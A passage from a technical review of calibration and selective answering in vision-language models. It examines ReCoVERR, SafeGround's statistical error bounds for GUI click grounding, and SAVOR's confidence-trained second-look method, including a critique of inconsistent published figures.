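The rule for accepting evidence may explain part of the excess. If an answer depends on two independent facts, each with a 90% chance of being right, both are right only 81% of the time. The same model also supplies the first answer and most of the later evidence, so one misreading of the image can affect both.

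ReCoVERR was designed to increase coverage, and it did so by accepting more errors. For LLaVA-1.5, it added about 172 right answers and 31 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. This is a net benefit unless a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good. As in the earlier work, a program made every decision and users saw no confidence scores.

### Statistical guarantees

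A threshold that worked on a small sample may have done so by luck. SafeGround therefore uses a statistical bound. The developer collects labelled examples, counts the $n$ clicks that a threshold accepts and the $X$ of these that are wrong, and computes the highest error rate $R$ that is still plausible:

$$R_{upper} = \sup \{ R : \Pr(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le X) \ge \delta \}$$

$\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ clicks if each has a chance $R$ of being wrong. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05, for 95% confidence. If the threshold accepts 100 clicks and 5 are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10.2%. A developer who wants at most 10% errors would have to reject that threshold, although the measured error rate is 5%.

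Showing that an error rate is very low requires many examples. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of accepted clicks are wrong, a developer needs at least 299 accepted examples with no errors.

SafeGround uses the least strict threshold whose bound stays below the chosen limit. It accepts the clicks that pass and sends the others to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the share of correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult benchmark that uses professional software. Gemini alone scored 53.3%.

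| Model | Alone | With Gemini, 34% error limit | With Gemini, 50% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5 7B | 52.4% | 58.7% | 52.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 41.6% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| GTA1 7B | 46.9% | not attainable | 50.0% |

Even the strictest of these limits allows about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong, which would be unacceptable for approving payments. For GTA1, no threshold could meet any of the tested limits below 46%. This is useful to know before deploying a system, but it means the guarantee can't make up for a weak model or a poor uncertainty score.

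The limit also covers only the clicks that the first model makes. With Holo1.5 and the 34% limit, 41.3% of all clicks were wrong, because the system sent the harder cases to Gemini, which often failed on them too. The combination was still more accurate than either model alone. With the 50% limit, all six combinations did worse than Gemini alone, though they used it less often.

The 95% figure may be somewhat optimistic because the bound applies to a threshold chosen in advance. SafeGround instead tries many thresholds and keeps the largest one that passes, which gives more chances for one to pass by chance. The average error rate over 100 random splits of the data still stayed below the limit for every model, so the effect seems small on this benchmark.

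A change in the images is a greater risk. Cui and colleagues set a threshold on one collection of photographs so that no more than 8% of the accepted boxes should be wrong, but the guarantee failed for two Qwen2.5-VL models on another collection, Objects365. Such guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled examples used to set the threshold, so a hospital that buys a new scanner may have to label new examples before it can rely on the same error limit.

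### Correcting answers with a second look

In *SAVOR*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence and used it to decide when the models should look at the image again. Each model gives one confidence score for the whole answer and one for each phrase that the image can confirm, such as one naming an object or its colour.

During training, the model attempts each question eight times. The main reward, as in RLCR, is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Smaller terms reward a lower ECE across the eight attempts, accurate confidence in individual phrases and shorter answers.

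The model can also reply "I am not sure." This reply earns 0.25 if fewer than 40% of the attempts were right and most were wrong, and loses 0.15 if the question was answerable. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, an answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average from the accuracy and confidence terms. Declining with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.25, so it is the better choice on hard questions.

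After training, the system accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.5. Otherwise, it finds the smallest box that contains at least 10% of the model's attention to the image, enlarges that region and queries the model again. If the new confidence is also below 0.5, the system declines to answer. It took this second look on 14.2% of questions, which increased the average response time by 16.5%.

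The table shows the results for InternVL3 8B on the hardest POPE questions. The last column shows the error rate after the system declines to answer the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Error among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.645 | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without the confidence reward | 0.272 | 0.588 | 10.8% |
| SAVOR | 0.085 | 0.864 | 6.2% |

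Of the 900 answers accepted per 1,000 questions, about 97 were wrong with ordinary reinforcement learning and about 56 with SAVOR. This is the study's closest measure of confident errors, although a 90% acceptance rate is generous. SAVOR also reduced the share of hallucinated objects in image descriptions from 8.3% to 6.2%, but that is an average rate, regardless of confidence.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, the trained model was right 68.7% of the time, so it was wrong on 31.3%. Even if the least confident tenth of its answers were all wrong, the error rate among the rest would be almost 24%, but Ding and colleagues report 9.4%. They may have used different questions for the two figures. The ECE of 0.272 in the table is also too high for a model that is merely overconfident, because the 9.4% figure implies an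 overall error rate of no more than 20%. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

Removing parts of the method showed that calibration and accuracy improved for largely separate reasons. Without the confidence reward, ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.268, but the F1 score on POPE, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 92.4 to 91.8. Without the second look, ECE stayed at 0.085 and F1 fell to 90.5, slightly below the 90.9 from ordinary reinforcement learning. The second look therefore corrected some wrong answers on POPE, but better calibration alone did little to reduce them.

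These results are slightly puzzling because the system looks again when its confidence falls below 0.5. A badly overconfident model should rarely fall below that threshold, so removing the confidence reward should also have removed most of the benefit of the second look. Counting how often the model looked again in that test would help explain this.

Ding and colleagues don't report how many right answers the second look made wrong. A net gain of 19 right answers per 1,000 questions could mean 19 corrections and no new errors, or 40 corrections and 21 new errors. Visual contrastive decoding, which also changes answers automatically, made 761 right answers wrong in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' test. Zooming in can also introduce errors by removing the surroundings needed to judge a position or make a comparison, and Ding and colleagues report that the method still fails on complex spatial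 questions.

The second look can't correct a confident error, because the system never re-examines an answer with a confidence of 0.5 or more. If the model reports a lung in a brain scan with a confidence of 0.9, the answer goes straight to the user. Any reduction in such errors has to come from the training, which may correct the answer or lower its confidence enough to trigger the check. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would make the system re-examine this answer too, but it would take more time and could turn more right answers into wrong ones. The reported results all use the 0.5 threshold, and the experiments didn't test how people would respond to the confidence scores.
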